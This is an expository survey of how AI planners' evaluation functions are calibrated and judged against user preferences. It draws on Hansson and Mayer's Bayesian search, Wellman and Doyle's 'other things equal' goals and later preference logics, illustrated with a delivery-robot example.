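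To test such a function, a designer collects the positions it rated 0.7 and checks whether the player went on to win about 70 percent of them. Every other rating should match its win rate in the same way. The test makes sense only for a stated population of players, because under perfect play every position is won, drawn or lost, and the probability of winning is 0 or 1. A rating of 0.7 therefore reflects the players' limits as well as the position, and a function that is accurate for beginners may be very inaccurate for masters.

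Wellman and Doyle add that even in chess "winning isn't everything", because draws and the game's importance within a match also matter. Suppose one line of play has a 50 percent chance of winning and otherwise loses, while another has a 40 percent chance of winning and otherwise draws. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, the first line averages 0.5 points and the second averages 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Given the same probabilities, a player who wants the most points on average should choose the second line, but a player who must win the last game to take the match should choose the first.

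This often happens in planning, because many plans may be certain to reach the goal. If the delivery robot's goal is to deliver something, plans A, B and C all succeed with probability 1, so even a perfect estimate of that probability cannot distinguish between them.

### A number to treat as evidence

All these proposals treat the function's output as an estimate of some quantity, and most programs then act as though the estimate were exact. In *Heuristic Search as Evidential Reasoning*, a 1989 workshop paper, Hansson and Mayer (2013) call this the face-value assumption and consider it the real mistake. They treat the output like a reading from an unreliable sensor, which doesn't have to equal any particular quantity as long as one knows which outcomes tend to go with which readings.

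Each value of the function h has a probability distribution over outcomes, P(outcome | h). To calibrate h, a designer runs the program on a set of problems, records the estimate and the true outcome for each state, and tabulates how often each outcome occurred with each estimate. The table improves as the program solves more problems.

For example, the delivery robot's estimates, taken at face value, make the corridor door look better than the lift, with a total of 1 + 1 = 2 against 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose that, among past states with an estimate of 1, the true remaining cost was 1 in 40 percent of cases and 5 in 60 percent, and that an estimate of 2 was always correct. The expected remaining cost at the door is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4, which makes a total of 4.4, so the robot should take the lift even though the function hasn't changed.

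Looking further ahead now supplies more evidence about the same unknown cost. Suppose the planner evaluates a point beyond the door and gets an estimate of 4. Suppose also that this reading would turn up 10 percent of the time if the true cost at the door were 1, and 80 percent of the time if it were 5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cost is 5 becomes

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.48 / 0.52 ≈ 0.92.

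The expected cost at the door rises from 3.4 to about 4.7.

Hansson and Mayer link one state's cost to another's through constraints that hold in any problem of the same kind. In path planning, the distances of two neighbouring points from the goal can differ by no more than the distance between the points. If A is 17 feet from the goal and B is one foot from A, then B is between 16 and 18 feet from the goal. If another neighbour of B, also one foot away, turns out to be 19 feet from the goal, B must be exactly 18 feet from it. When the distances are uncertain, the same constraint changes their probabilities. Their program, the Bayesian Problem Solver (BPS), passes this information up and down the search tree, so that each state's probability distribution takes account of all the estimates in the tree. A conventional lookahead search uses only the estimates at the far edge of the tree and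 discards the ones in between.

Hansson and Mayer argue that deeper search doesn't necessarily make up for bad estimates. Defenders of the face-value approach would say it does, since estimates usually improve closer to the goal, but Hansson and Mayer reply that most branches don't lead closer to the goal. Most states at the edge of the tree are at least as far from the goal as the starting state, their estimates are no better, and a larger tree has more chances to contain a misleadingly low estimate.

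Hansson and Mayer tested this on the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3-by-3 frame with one empty square. The heuristic was Manhattan distance, the total number of squares the tiles would have to travel to reach their goal positions if they could pass through one another. This is another relaxed problem, so the heuristic never overestimates the number of moves needed. One program, Minimin, searched every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and moved toward the state with the lowest estimate. BPS used the same search and heuristic, but moved toward the state with the shortest expected distance to the goal. They measured how often each program's move led closer to the goal.

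BPS passed 70 percent after looking fewer than 7 moves ahead, which took about 175 nodes (states in the search tree). Minimin had to look 25 moves ahead and use about 6 million nodes to reach 70 percent.

The gap is less informative than it looks, because 70 percent is a low standard at that depth. Hansson and Mayer left out starting states closer to the goal than the depth of the search, and in the Eight Puzzle a state far from the goal has few moves that lead even further away. They note that random moves from states at least 25 moves out are right nearly 69 percent of the time. Minimin therefore searched 6 million nodes to do about one percentage point better than chance. This makes Minimin look even worse, but it also means that the ratio of 6 million to 175 depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen for the comparison.

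The Eight Puzzle also has only 181,440 states, so a search of 6 million nodes visits the same states repeatedly. A program that recorded the states it had visited could search the entire puzzle with far less work. Hansson and Mayer were using the puzzle as a small model of problems too large to search completely, where the poor quality of Minimin's moves matters more than the node count.

BPS had an advantage too, because Hansson and Mayer had calibrated it on the solutions to every state of the puzzle, which would not be available for a problem that still needed solving. When they calibrated it on 1,000 random problems and the 500 states nearest the goal instead, BPS needed about 750 nodes to reach 70 percent. This fairer figure is still a very large improvement on Minimin.

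Hansson and Mayer ran a further experiment to find out where Minimin's good moves came from. In 17 states of the puzzle the Manhattan distance is 3 or less, and 15 of these are within three moves of the goal. They called such states beacons, because the estimate there is as good as perfect information. They changed the estimate at all 17 to 4 and ran Minimin again. Its results soon stopped improving with depth, and in the end it did little better than random moves. Restoring the correct value at the goal state alone recovered much of the lost performance. Minimin had improved with depth mainly because a deeper search was more likely to reach the goal, which would rarely happen in a large problem.

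A designer can test a calibrated function by solving new problems and checking whether the outcomes occur as often as the table predicts. The table holds only for problems like those used to build it, so a robot that moves to a different building needs a new one. When BPS combines evidence, it treats a state reached by two routes as two separate states and so counts the same evidence twice. Hansson and Mayer suspected that this was affecting their results even in small trees. Correcting it exactly is NP-hard.

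Despite these problems, their proposal is the most useful of the five when nobody can interpret the function. UCPOP's count of threats didn't seem to estimate anything, but a designer could still have recorded how much work remained at each value of the count to find out whether the count was informative.

### What the prediction is worth

Suppose the delivery planner had perfect versions of all these estimates, so that it correctly predicted what each plan delivers, how much fuel it uses and that it is certain to work. The planner still could not identify plan A as the one the user wants, because its predictions don't include the 60 for medicine or the 10 for mail.

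Two of the proposals allow for such numbers. Abramson and Korf's formula includes a value for each ending, and Hansson and Mayer want a program to choose the action with the highest expected utility, although they used distance in their experiment. The score E also assigns values, 10 for each delivery, but they didn't come from the user. All five proposals specify what the function predicts, but not how much that is worth to the person the planner serves.

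## What a goal says about preferences

The value of each outcome has to come from the person the planner serves, but designers seldom have that person's full ranking of outcomes. They usually have a list of goals, such as "medicine delivered" and "mail delivered". Before judging an evaluation function against the user's preferences, a designer needs to know how much the list implies about those preferences. Wellman and Doyle showed in 1991 that a designer can infer little about preferences from goals alone.

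### Why outcomes with the goal don't always win

The simplest interpretation of a goal, that every outcome that meets it is at least as good as every outcome that doesn't, is probably too strong. For the hungry monkey, getting bananas after a long wait and a fall on a peel would have to be at least as good as any outcome without bananas. Wellman and Doyle point out that outcomes may also differ in whether the monkey wins the state lottery ten years later. A monkey that wins the lottery but gets no bananas is presumably better off than one that gets a single banana and a bruise.

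Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that, even if we set aside peels and lotteries, this interpretation fails whenever there are two independent goals. Suppose medicine and mail are both goals in this sense, and compare any outcome that has only the medicine with any outcome that has only the mail. Each must be at least as good as the other, because each meets a goal that the other doesn't. The user must therefore be indifferent between them.

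Fuel use can't break the tie, because delivering only the medicine is exactly as good as delivering only the mail, whether the medicine delivery uses 4 units of fuel or 400. The user therefore can't prefer using 4 units to using 400. In general, the interpretation allows only three grades of outcome (all goals met, some met or none met), and every partial success is as good as every other. Plans A and B would have to be equally good, although their utilities are 52 and 8.

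*Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) gives a more familiar example. If high pay is better than low pay and short hours are better than long hours in this sense, then a well-paid job with long hours is exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours. Someone who prefers the well-paid job can't add that preference without contradiction.

### Goals when other things are equal

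Wellman and Doyle instead compare only outcomes that are alike in every other respect (ceteris paribus, or "other things being equal"). What counts as "every other respect" depends on how one describes the outcomes, so they begin with a framing, a choice of attributes that gives each outcome its own description. If Ω is the set of outcomes, a framing is a one-to-one map

φ: Ω → A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ,

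where each A is the set of values one attribute can take. The framing is exact if every combination of values describes some outcome in Ω. For the delivery robot, the attributes could be whether it delivers the medicine, whether it delivers the mail, and how much fuel it uses. This framing is exact only if Ω includes outcomes the robot can't bring about, such as delivering both items on no fuel.

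To test whether a condition γ is a goal, we split each description into two parts, whether γ holds and everything else. Wellman and Doyle call everything else the residual. With ¬γ for "γ does not hold" and ≿ for "is at least as good as", the definition is:

γ is a goal in φ if (γ, b) ≿ (¬γ, b) for every residual b that occurs with both γ and ¬γ.

A goal γ is strict if its opposite is not also a goal. This means the person prefers γ in at least one comparison, rather than being indifferent in all of them.

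Medicine is a strict goal for the delivery robot's user because it adds 60 to the utility regardless of mail and fuel. Mail is also a strict goal because it always adds 10. The user may be indifferent to a goal in some circumstances but may never prefer that it fail. Mail would still be a strict goal if the user didn't care about it on Sundays, but it wouldn't be a goal at all if the user wanted no mail on Sundays and the framing included the day of the week.

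A set of goals also produces an order of its own, the goal-preference order. For goals γ₁ to γₘ, the residual is now whatever none of the goals covers. Outcome ω ranks at least as high as outcome ω′ if

- ω and ω′ have the same residual, and
- ω meets every goal that ω′ meets.

The first condition is strict because the goals contain no information about the residual, so the person could have any preferences about it.

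### The raincoat

Whether a condition is a goal can depend on the framing. Wellman and Doyle show this with a dog owner who has a raincoat. Other things being equal, the owner would rather the dog had no fleas and would rather not be out in the rain. The owner prefers to wear the raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise.

If the attributes are "raincoat", "in the rain" and "no fleas", then being flea-free and being out of the rain are both goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because the owner prefers to wear one in the rain and to go without one when it's dry.

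Now replace "in the rain" with two attributes, "out of the rain with a raincoat" and "out of the rain without a raincoat". Each outcome still has its own description. Leaving out the fleas, which play no part, the descriptions are:

| Situation | Raincoat | Out of the rain with a raincoat | Out of the rain without a raincoat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain, raincoat on | yes | no | no |
| In the rain, no raincoat | no | no | no |
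| Out of the rain, raincoat on | yes | yes | no |
| Out of the rain, no raincoat | no | no | yes |

The definition compares rows that differ in the "raincoat" column and agree in the other two. Only the two rainy rows meet this condition, and the owner prefers the one with the raincoat. So wearing a raincoat is a goal in this framing, although the owner's preferences haven't changed. The definition no longer compares the dry rows, because taking off the raincoat in dry conditions now also changes two other attributes.

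### Three results about goals and framings

Wellman and Doyle state four propositions without proofs, but Doyle and colleagues prove close counterparts, and the ideas are short.

Proposition 1 applies when one framing includes every comparison in a second framing, and possibly more. Any goal in the first framing is then also a goal in the second, because a condition that wins or ties every comparison in a set also does so in any subset. If γ is a strict goal in the second framing, ¬γ can't be a goal in the first, because the first includes the comparison that γ won.

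Wellman and Doyle add that an exact framing makes all the comparisons that any other framing makes, so that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. This is not true in general. Suppose the delivery robot uses either 2 or 10 units of fuel, and leave out the medicine. The user's utilities are:

| | 2 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Mail delivered | 6 | −10 |
| No mail | −4 | −20 |

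With mail and fuel as the attributes, the framing is exact and mail is a strict goal. The framing is still exact if we replace fuel with an odd attribute, "matched", which is true if the robot delivers the mail on 2 units of fuel or fails to deliver it on 10. But among the unmatched outcomes, delivering the mail on 10 units (−10) is worse than not delivering it on 2 units (−4), so mail is no longer a strict goal. A designer therefore needs attributes that make sense to the user as well as an exact framing.

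The proposition is still useful in practice when a planner learns that some outcomes are impossible. Doyle and colleagues prove a version for this case, showing that every goal remains a goal among the remaining outcomes. Doyle and Wellman note that a strict preference may no longer be strict, because the outcomes that made it so may have been ruled out.

Proposition 2 covers conditions like the raincoat, where neither the condition nor its opposite is a strict goal. According to the proposition, either such a condition makes no difference to preference in any framing, or one framing makes it a strict goal and another makes its opposite a strict goal. The proof works by choosing attributes that keep only the desired comparisons. The framing in the raincoat table keeps the rainy comparison. Splitting "in the rain", instead of "out of the rain", into two attributes keeps the dry comparison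 and makes going without a raincoat the goal.

The proposition is stated for "some framing", but the sentence introducing it mentions an exact framing, and the proposition needs that restriction. If one attribute were a unique serial number for each outcome, no two outcomes would agree on everything else. There would then be no outcomes to compare, so the framing would contain no strict goals, however strong the person's preferences were.

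Proposition 3 is that, in an exact framing, the goal-preference order ranks one outcome at least as high as another exactly when every preference order that fits the goals does so too. The goals imply each of these rankings because adding the missing goals to the lower outcome, one at a time, leads to the higher one. Each step changes one goal and leaves everything else the same, so no step makes things worse. The goals imply no other rankings because, as Doyle and colleagues show, when such steps don't connect two outcomes, a person could hold all the goals and still prefer either one.

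The first half of the argument requires intermediate outcomes, in which exactly one item is delivered. Without them, there would be no outcomes to compare under the separate goals "medicine" and "mail", and a person could hold both goals and still prefer delivering neither item to delivering both. Doyle and Wellman suggest including enough outcomes, real or fictitious, to complete the chain of comparisons.

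### The parts of a compound goal

Planners routinely break a goal into parts. Given "box B is at a and box C is at a", STRIPS can work on one box and then the other. This seems to assume that a person who wants two things together also wants each of them.

Proposition 4 supports reasoning in the opposite direction. If γ is a goal, then "γ and γ′" is a goal in a suitable framing, whatever γ′ is. The framing fixes γ′ as true, so the compound is true exactly when γ is, and the comparison reduces to γ against ¬γ. Similarly, "γ or γ′" is a goal in a framing that fixes γ′ as false. The converses fail, so a compound can be a goal when its parts are not.

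Doyle and colleagues prove this with a ranking of four outcomes, which a hospital example can illustrate. A drug comes as a powder and a liquid that a nurse has to mix. The nurse most wants both. Having neither is second best, because one part is useless without the other and somebody has to store it and keep a record of it. Powder alone is third and liquid alone is last. "Powder and liquid delivered" is a goal because the nurse prefers it to all three alternatives. "Powder delivered" is not a goal, because without the liquid the nurse would rather not have the powder. "Liquid delivered" is not a goal either, because without the powder the nurse would rather not have the liquid.

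A planner that splits this goal in two might deliver the powder before the liquid turns out to be out of stock. It would count one of the two subgoals as achieved, but the nurse would be worse off than if the robot had stayed in the depot.

Joining goals is safer than splitting them. Doyle and colleagues prove that when two simple goals concern different facts, "both" and "at least one" are also goals in their logic. Their logic uses the basic yes-or-no facts as attributes, and joining can also fail if the problem is framed differently.

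Doyle and Wellman agree that hardly any large problem can be solved without splitting it up, and they don't want planners to give up useful methods because the logic doesn't guarantee them. They write that someone looking for the tallest, smartest Patagonians could do worse than to begin with the tallest and the smartest. They ask designers only to recognise that splitting a goal may lead to choices that conflict with the preferences, or may add assumptions about the preferences that nobody stated. The designer of a delivery robot can easily check for this by asking the user what should happen if only one part is available. This makes Proposition 4 probably the most useful of the four in practice.

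### What the goals imply about the four plans

In the delivery example, the goals are medicine and mail, and the residual is fuel. Plans A, B, C and D use 4, 1, 12 and 0 units. No two plans have the same residual, so the goal-preference order ranks none of the six pairs. It doesn't even rank plan C, which achieves both goals, above plan D, which achieves neither.

An obvious repair is to add that less fuel is better, other things being equal. Wellman and Doyle suggest extending their definition this way to any attribute with a preferred direction. The residual is then empty, and one plan beats another if it meets every goal the other meets and uses no more fuel.

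| Pair | Plan that uses more fuel | Extra fuel | What only that plan delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 3 | medicine |
| A and C | C | 8 | mail |
| A and D | A | 4 | medicine |
| B and C | C | 11 | medicine |
| B and D | B | 1 | mail |
| C and D | C | 12 | medicine and mail |

In every pair, the plan that uses more fuel delivers something the other doesn't. The larger set of statements still ranks none of the six pairs, because statements about one attribute at a time can't settle such trade-offs.

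These statements are useful for ruling out waste. The corridor route to the ward uses 6 units to deliver the medicine and the lift route uses 4. The rest is equal, so the lift route is better. But the statements don't settle the planner's difficult choice among A, B, C and D.

A more serious problem for the designer is that the score E is consistent with all three statements. E adds 10 for each delivery and subtracts the fuel, so it ranks medicine above no medicine, mail above no mail and less fuel above more, as the user's utility does. Yet it ranks plan B first, whereas the user prefers plan A. Wellman and Doyle acknowledge that giving each goal a fixed bonus is consistent with their definitions, but object that it imposes regularities that go "far beyond the ordinarily intended preferential content of goals". In this example, E gives medicine and mail the same value, which doesn't follow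 from their both being goals.

So the list of goals can't show that E is wrong. A designer also needs to know how much the user values each goal relative to the others and to fuel, and whether achieving one goal changes the value of another. A utility function contains this information.

Achieving one more goal does not always improve the result either. Plan C delivers everything plan A does, plus the mail, but the user still prefers A. Wellman and Doyle make the same point about expected utility. Achieving a goal is better than not achieving it when other things are equal, but achieving it may change those other things.

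### Is the choice of attributes arbitrary?

The raincoat example suggests an objection to the whole account. If the designer's list of attributes determines whether wearing a raincoat is a goal, then designers can get the goals they want by choosing a suitable list. Proposition 2 strengthens the objection, because for any condition with conflicting comparisons, each side has a framing that supports it.

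Wellman and Doyle offer three remedies:

- **Qualify the goal.** "If I am in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat" is a goal in a suitable framing, because the only situation that violates it is being in the rain without one.
- **Find a more fundamental goal.** The owner wears a raincoat in order to stay dry, and "I am dry" expresses this directly.
- **Make the goal conditional.** Among outcomes in which the owner is in the rain, wearing a raincoat is a goal in the ordinary sense.

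All three remedies work for the raincoat, but only because the conflict is already obvious. A designer who has never considered dry weather won't think to add the qualification. Wellman and Doyle don't cover the remedies in full in their paper.

A better reply to the objection is that the framing doesn't affect the preference order. The owner ranks the four raincoat situations the same way under both descriptions, and only the short statements that summarise the ranking change. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who calls a condition a goal without saying what they are holding equal, but not against using preferences as the standard for judging a planner. A designer should agree on the attributes with the user before writing down any goals, then ask about each goal under several circumstances. If the user hesitates over the raincoat when asked about a sunny day, that reveals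 the conflict.

### Later accounts of "other things equal"

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a logic on preference with other things equal in 1963, before the idea was used in planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), the central difficulty is still how to interpret "other things equal". A man may prefer red wine to white, but not if the red is poisonous, so a formal account has to specify when two situations are the same apart from the colour of the wine.

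In 1994, Doyle and Wellman generalized their account so that it no longer starts from attributes. They sort outcomes into classes, which can vary with the conditions being compared, and compare only outcomes in the same class. The new account covers the earlier framings as special cases, but it doesn't specify which classes a designer should use.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (not the Hansson who worked on the Eight Puzzle) required the compared alternatives to be only similar in other respects, not identical. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001), he recalls telling his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that it was better than any square table that did not differ from it "significantly" in height, wood, finish, price and so on.

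In *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, Hansson (1996) derives such statements from preferences over a limited set of alternatives. A function selects the pairs of alternatives that are relevant to a comparison, and the statement holds if the first member of every selected pair is at least as good as the second. In one version, the function selects the pairs that are most alike. The alternatives needn't describe the whole world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* argues, people can't deliberate about anything that large, so it is more realistic to include only the aspects under consideration.

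Treating similar fuel figures as equal would help with the delivery plans, where no two figures are the same. If the user treats differences of up to 4 units as insignificant, plans A and B both beat D, which matches the utilities. But if the limit is 8 units, C beats A because C also delivers the mail, although the user prefers A. The limit has to stay below the 5 units of fuel that the user would use to deliver the mail, so the designer must already know something about the trade-off. Small differences also add up. With a limit of 4, 0 units counts as equal to 4 and 4 as equal to 8, but 0 doesn't count as equal to 8. Such a limit therefore can't sort outcomes into the separate classes that Doyle and Wellman use.

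Hansson also corrected a smaller fault in how most of these logics interpret "p is better than q". They compare p without q against q without p. This fails for "working hard and earning a lot is better than working hard", because nobody can do the first without the second. In the logic of Doyle and colleagues, such a statement and its reverse are both automatically true, so "medicine and mail is better than medicine" and "medicine is better than medicine and mail" would both be true. When p without q is impossible, Hansson uses p as it stands, so the medicine example compares delivering both with delivering only the medicine.

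van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, took the most explicit approach and wrote the things to hold equal into the preference statement itself. Each statement carries a list, Γ, and applies only to situations that agree on everything in the list. In their example, a person prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, both with boots and without them, but would rather have an umbrella and boots than a raincoat and no boots. The preference for the raincoat holds if Γ contains the boots and fails if Γ is empty.

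If Γ is empty, "medicine is better than no medicine" means that every outcome with the medicine beats every outcome without it, which is the interpretation that failed at the start. Adding items to Γ weakens the statement by removing comparisons, until so much must be equal that no comparisons remain. A designer who writes "medicine, with the mail and the fuel held equal" has chosen a point between these extremes, and a user can check that choice.

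For a finite list, van Benthem and colleagues give a complete set of rules for reasoning with such statements. They also show how to translate these statements into a simpler logic by going through every combination of the listed facts (1,024 for ten yes-or-no facts). But a list of "everything else" has no obvious end, and the general case of infinite lists was still an open problem in 2025, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

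Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, set these definitions side by side. In slightly simplified form, they are:

| Account | Two outcomes are otherwise equal if |
|---|---|
| von Wright | they agree on every fact the statement doesn't mention |
| Doyle and colleagues | they agree on every fact that can't affect whether the two conditions hold |
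| Doyle and Wellman | they belong to the same class, with classes that may depend on the context |
| Hansson | they are as similar as the two conditions allow |
| van Benthem and colleagues | they agree on every item in a stated list |

For judging a planner, the stated list seems the best choice, because it leaves the least for the designer and the user to misunderstand.

A rival approach takes a preference to hold in normal circumstances, rather than with other things equal. Someone may normally prefer red wine to white but prefer white with fish. Their preference for red doesn't hold with other things equal, because it reverses when both meals include fish. *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) develops a logic for preferences with such exceptions. A condition is a goal in given circumstances if it holds in all the best outcomes that those circumstances allow.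 The logic allows a user to prefer coffee, but tea if the urn is empty and coffee would take a while, and coffee after all if it is late at night.

This handles the raincoat without special framing, since the best outcomes in the rain include a raincoat and the best outcomes in dry weather don't. It can also guide a planner that can't achieve everything. If the robot can make only one delivery, the best remaining outcomes for this user include the medicine, so delivering the medicine becomes the goal. But the user has to specify that medicine matters more than mail, because the two original goals didn't include that information.

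### Goals as commitments

All of these accounts treat a goal as something a person wants. In most planners, the program is also committed to pursuing the goal. Wellman and Doyle set this commitment aside, call their account partial for that reason, and refer readers to Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 work on intention.

Even in the delivery example, a goal can fill one of the two roles without the other. The user wants the mail delivered, other things being equal, so mail delivery is a goal in the preference sense. But the best plan is A, which leaves the mail in the depot, so a robot that serves the user well won't adopt mail delivery as a goal in the other sense. The preference account also provides no rule for when a robot halfway to the ward should stop and reconsider because a new request has arrived.

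Wellman and Doyle credit this neglected role with much of the practical value of goals. Once a planner commits to delivering the medicine, it can treat that attribute as fixed, search for ways to achieve it, and stop when it finds one.

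## Turning preference statements into a usable standard

The goals in the delivery example don't rank any of the six pairs of plans, even with "less fuel is better" added. An assessor therefore needs more information about the user's preferences, in a form that a program can apply to any plan. The assessor can collect it by asking well-chosen questions, but writing it as a formula is risky, because a formula that scores every plan also scores plans the user never discussed.

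### From statements to a graph

*Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) gives a method for turning "other things being equal" statements into a utility function. The method works with features that are either true or false, so fuel needs a cut-off. Suppose fuel use is low if a plan uses 4 units or less, and high if it uses about 12. An outcome can then be written as three digits, for medicine, mail and low fuel in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Plan A is 101, B is 011, C is 110 and D is 001.

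The program first translates each statement into rules about patterns of digits, with a star for any feature that must be the same on both sides. "Medicine is better than no medicine" becomes 1\*\* ≻ 0\*\*, where ≻ means "is better than". This rule covers four comparisons, one for each way of filling in the stars. The statements about mail and fuel become \*1\* ≻ \*0\* and \*\*1 ≻ \*\*0.

A compound statement can produce several rules. Suppose the user says that medicine on low fuel is better than mail. The program lists the outcomes where the first part is true and the second false (here only 101), then those where the second is true and the first false (110, 011 and 010). Each pairing of an outcome from the first list with one from the second gives a rule, so the statement ranks plan A above both B and C. The user may not have realised that it also covered plan C, which delivers the medicine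 too.

Suppose the user adds that medicine on high fuel is better than no medicine on low fuel, or 1\*0 ≻ 0\*1. The program now draws a graph with a point for each outcome and an arrow from the better outcome to the worse one in every comparison the rules cover. One outcome is better than another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Here a path runs from A to C to B to D, which matches the order of the user's utilities (52, 46, 8 and 0).

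Before assigning numbers, the program checks the graph for cycles. If the user also said that mail is better than medicine, an arrow would run from 011 back to 101, and each outcome would be better than the other. Such a cycle means that the statements conflict, and the user has to decide which one to withdraw.

Finally, the program derives a utility function from the graph. One option is to count the outcomes reachable from each point by following the arrows. This gives 6 for A, 5 for C, 3 for B and 1 for D.

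The function is consistent with all five statements and ranks the four plans correctly. But suppose the lift breaks down, and the robot can either deliver only the medicine on 12 units of fuel or carry out plan B. The function ranks plan B higher, because it scores 3 and the medicine trip (outcome 100) scores 2. The user prefers the medicine trip, which has a utility of 36, compared with 8 for plan B. None of the five statements covers this comparison, even indirectly, so the function's ranking came from the way the program counts outcomes.

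### Four functions from the same statements

McGeachie and Doyle give four ways to read numbers off the graph:

- **Minimizing:** the number of arrows on the longest path leading down from the outcome.
- **Descendant:** the number of outcomes below it, as in the delivery example.
- **Maximizing:** the length of the longest path in the whole graph, minus the length of the longest path leading down to the outcome.
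- **Topological:** the outcome's place in a list that puts every outcome above those it beats, with the highest number at the top.

They compare the four on an example with seven outcomes. The statements rank outcome 1 above outcome 2, outcome 3 above outcome 4, and outcome 4 above both outcome 5 and outcome 6. No statement concerns outcome 7.

| Outcome | Minimizing | Descendant | Maximizing | Topological |
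|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Every column is consistent with all the statements, yet outcome 7 ties for the lowest value in the first two columns, ties for the highest in the third and is last in the fourth. Another equally valid list would put it first. The functions also rank outcomes that the statements do mention differently. Outcome 3 ranks above outcome 1 in the first two columns, ties with it in the third and ranks below it in the fourth.

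McGeachie and Doyle point this out, and say that a program may order unrelated outcomes in whatever way is convenient. That is reasonable when the aim is to find some function that fits the statements, but an assessor who used such a function as the standard would mark a planner wrong for disagreeing with an arbitrary choice. It is safer to keep the graph as the standard and treat any pair of outcomes with no path between them as unsettled.

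Only the order of these numbers has a meaning, so they can't tell the assessor whether a small risk of failure is worth taking.

### The cost of the calculation

With N true-or-false features there are 2ᴺ possible outcomes, so 20 features give more than a million and 30 give more than a billion. The program needs to store only outcomes with arrows, but a few rules can add arrows to many outcomes. McGeachie and Doyle show that four rules over four features can put all 16 outcomes in a single chain. The same pattern with N features gives a chain of 2ᴺ outcomes, so counting along paths takes exponential time in the worst case.

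That doesn't prove that every method must be slow. The 16 outcomes are in the order of the binary numbers from 0 to 15, which a short formula can reproduce without a graph. McGeachie and Doyle left open how hard the problem is.

McGeachie's master's thesis (2002), which has the same title as the paper, reduces the work by splitting the features into groups that can be scored separately. The program assumes that the features are independent, then looks for pairs of rules that show otherwise. For example, someone may prefer to carry an umbrella when it isn't sunny and to leave it at home when it is. Those two rules show that the value of the umbrella depends on the weather. But if the user stated only the first rule, the program would find no conflict and wrongly treat the umbrella and the weather as independent. Decision analysts traditionally ask the person about independence, which takes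 longer but doesn't rely on the user happening to mention the exception.

### When points can be added

The score E gives each goal a fixed number of points, which assumes that a goal's value doesn't depend on what else the plan achieves.

*Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, 2012) gives two cases where the value of a set of goals isn't the sum of their separate values. A left or right shoe alone is worth nothing, but the pair is worth a lot. Two cars are worth less than twice as much as one. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 10 points, and a planner gives 5 points to each shoe. If fetching a shoe subtracts 3 points and there is time to fetch only one, the planner will fetch it for a net score of 2, but the user will be 3 points worse off because one shoe is useless.

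Wellman and Doyle explain what a separate score for one attribute presupposes. The attribute must be utility independent of the rest, meaning that preferences among gambles over its values don't change when the other attributes are fixed at different levels. With two attributes x and y, the utility function then has the form

u(x, y) = g(y) × u₁(x) + h(y), with g(y) greater than zero.

Here u₁ is the separate score for x, and g and h may depend on y. Points can be added only if g is also the same for every y.

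The two cars meet the first condition but not the second. If one car is worth 10 and two are worth 12, then a car adds 10 without the other and 2 with it. Having the car is better in both cases, so each car can have its own score, but the two scores don't sum to the value of having both. The shoes don't meet the first condition, because g would have to be zero when the other shoe is missing.

Points for two goals can be added if, with fuel and everything else fixed, the value of achieving both plus the value of achieving neither equals the sum of the values of achieving each alone. The shoes fail this test because 10 + 0 does not equal 0 + 0. For the delivery user, 70 + 0 equals 60 + 10, so adding points is fine. The score E is therefore suitable in form, but it gives the wrong number of points.

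With more attributes, a plain sum or product of separate scores requires every subset of the attributes to be independent of the rest. Wellman and Doyle note that many of these conditions can follow from the independence of a few overlapping groups, so the designer needn't check them all. In their example, a military planner rates a cargo movement by seven attributes, including expense, lateness and safety. The planner has one joint score for expense and lateness, and another for expense and the vehicles, facilities and crews used. Because both groups are independent and include expense, expense and lateness can each have a separate score.

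Where the stronger conditions fail, a more general formula still works if nearly every attribute is independent of the rest, but its number of constants grows as 2ⁿ for n attributes. Wellman and Doyle accept that a designer may sometimes use the simpler formula anyway and tolerate the errors. An assessor can accept this too, provided someone has estimated the size of those errors.

### Other ways to write preferences down

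The simplest numerical format in planning is net benefit, the values-minus-costs scheme used in the score E. Benton extends it with rewards for sets of goals. The shoes would get 0 each and 10 for the pair, and the cars 10 each and −8 for having both. A hotel reservation in Hawaii could have a reward that counts only if the traveller also has a ticket there. These rewards fix the problem with adding points, as long as the designer has thought of every set that matters.

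Rewards for final results can't express every preference a user might have. If the robot makes both deliveries, a user may want the medicine to arrive first, but the final state doesn't record the order. PDDL3, an extension of the standard planning language, lets a designer write conditions that a plan may violate for a penalty. These can be soft goals for the final state or preferences about the whole course of the plan, such as keeping a corridor clear. Benton uses it for deadlines with penalties that rise over time. For example, a delivery could lose 5 points if it is late, another 5 if it is an hour late, and so on up to a maximum. Designers usually add the penalties together, so the test for adding points also applies here.

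*Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) offers a richer language, LPP. In its example, Claire wants to be at home and no longer hungry. She can state conditions on the whole evening, such as never driving while it snows, and score alternatives by how far they fall short of her ideal, so lower scores are better. For food, spaghetti scores 0, pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. For convenience, take-out scores 0 and a restaurant 0.7.

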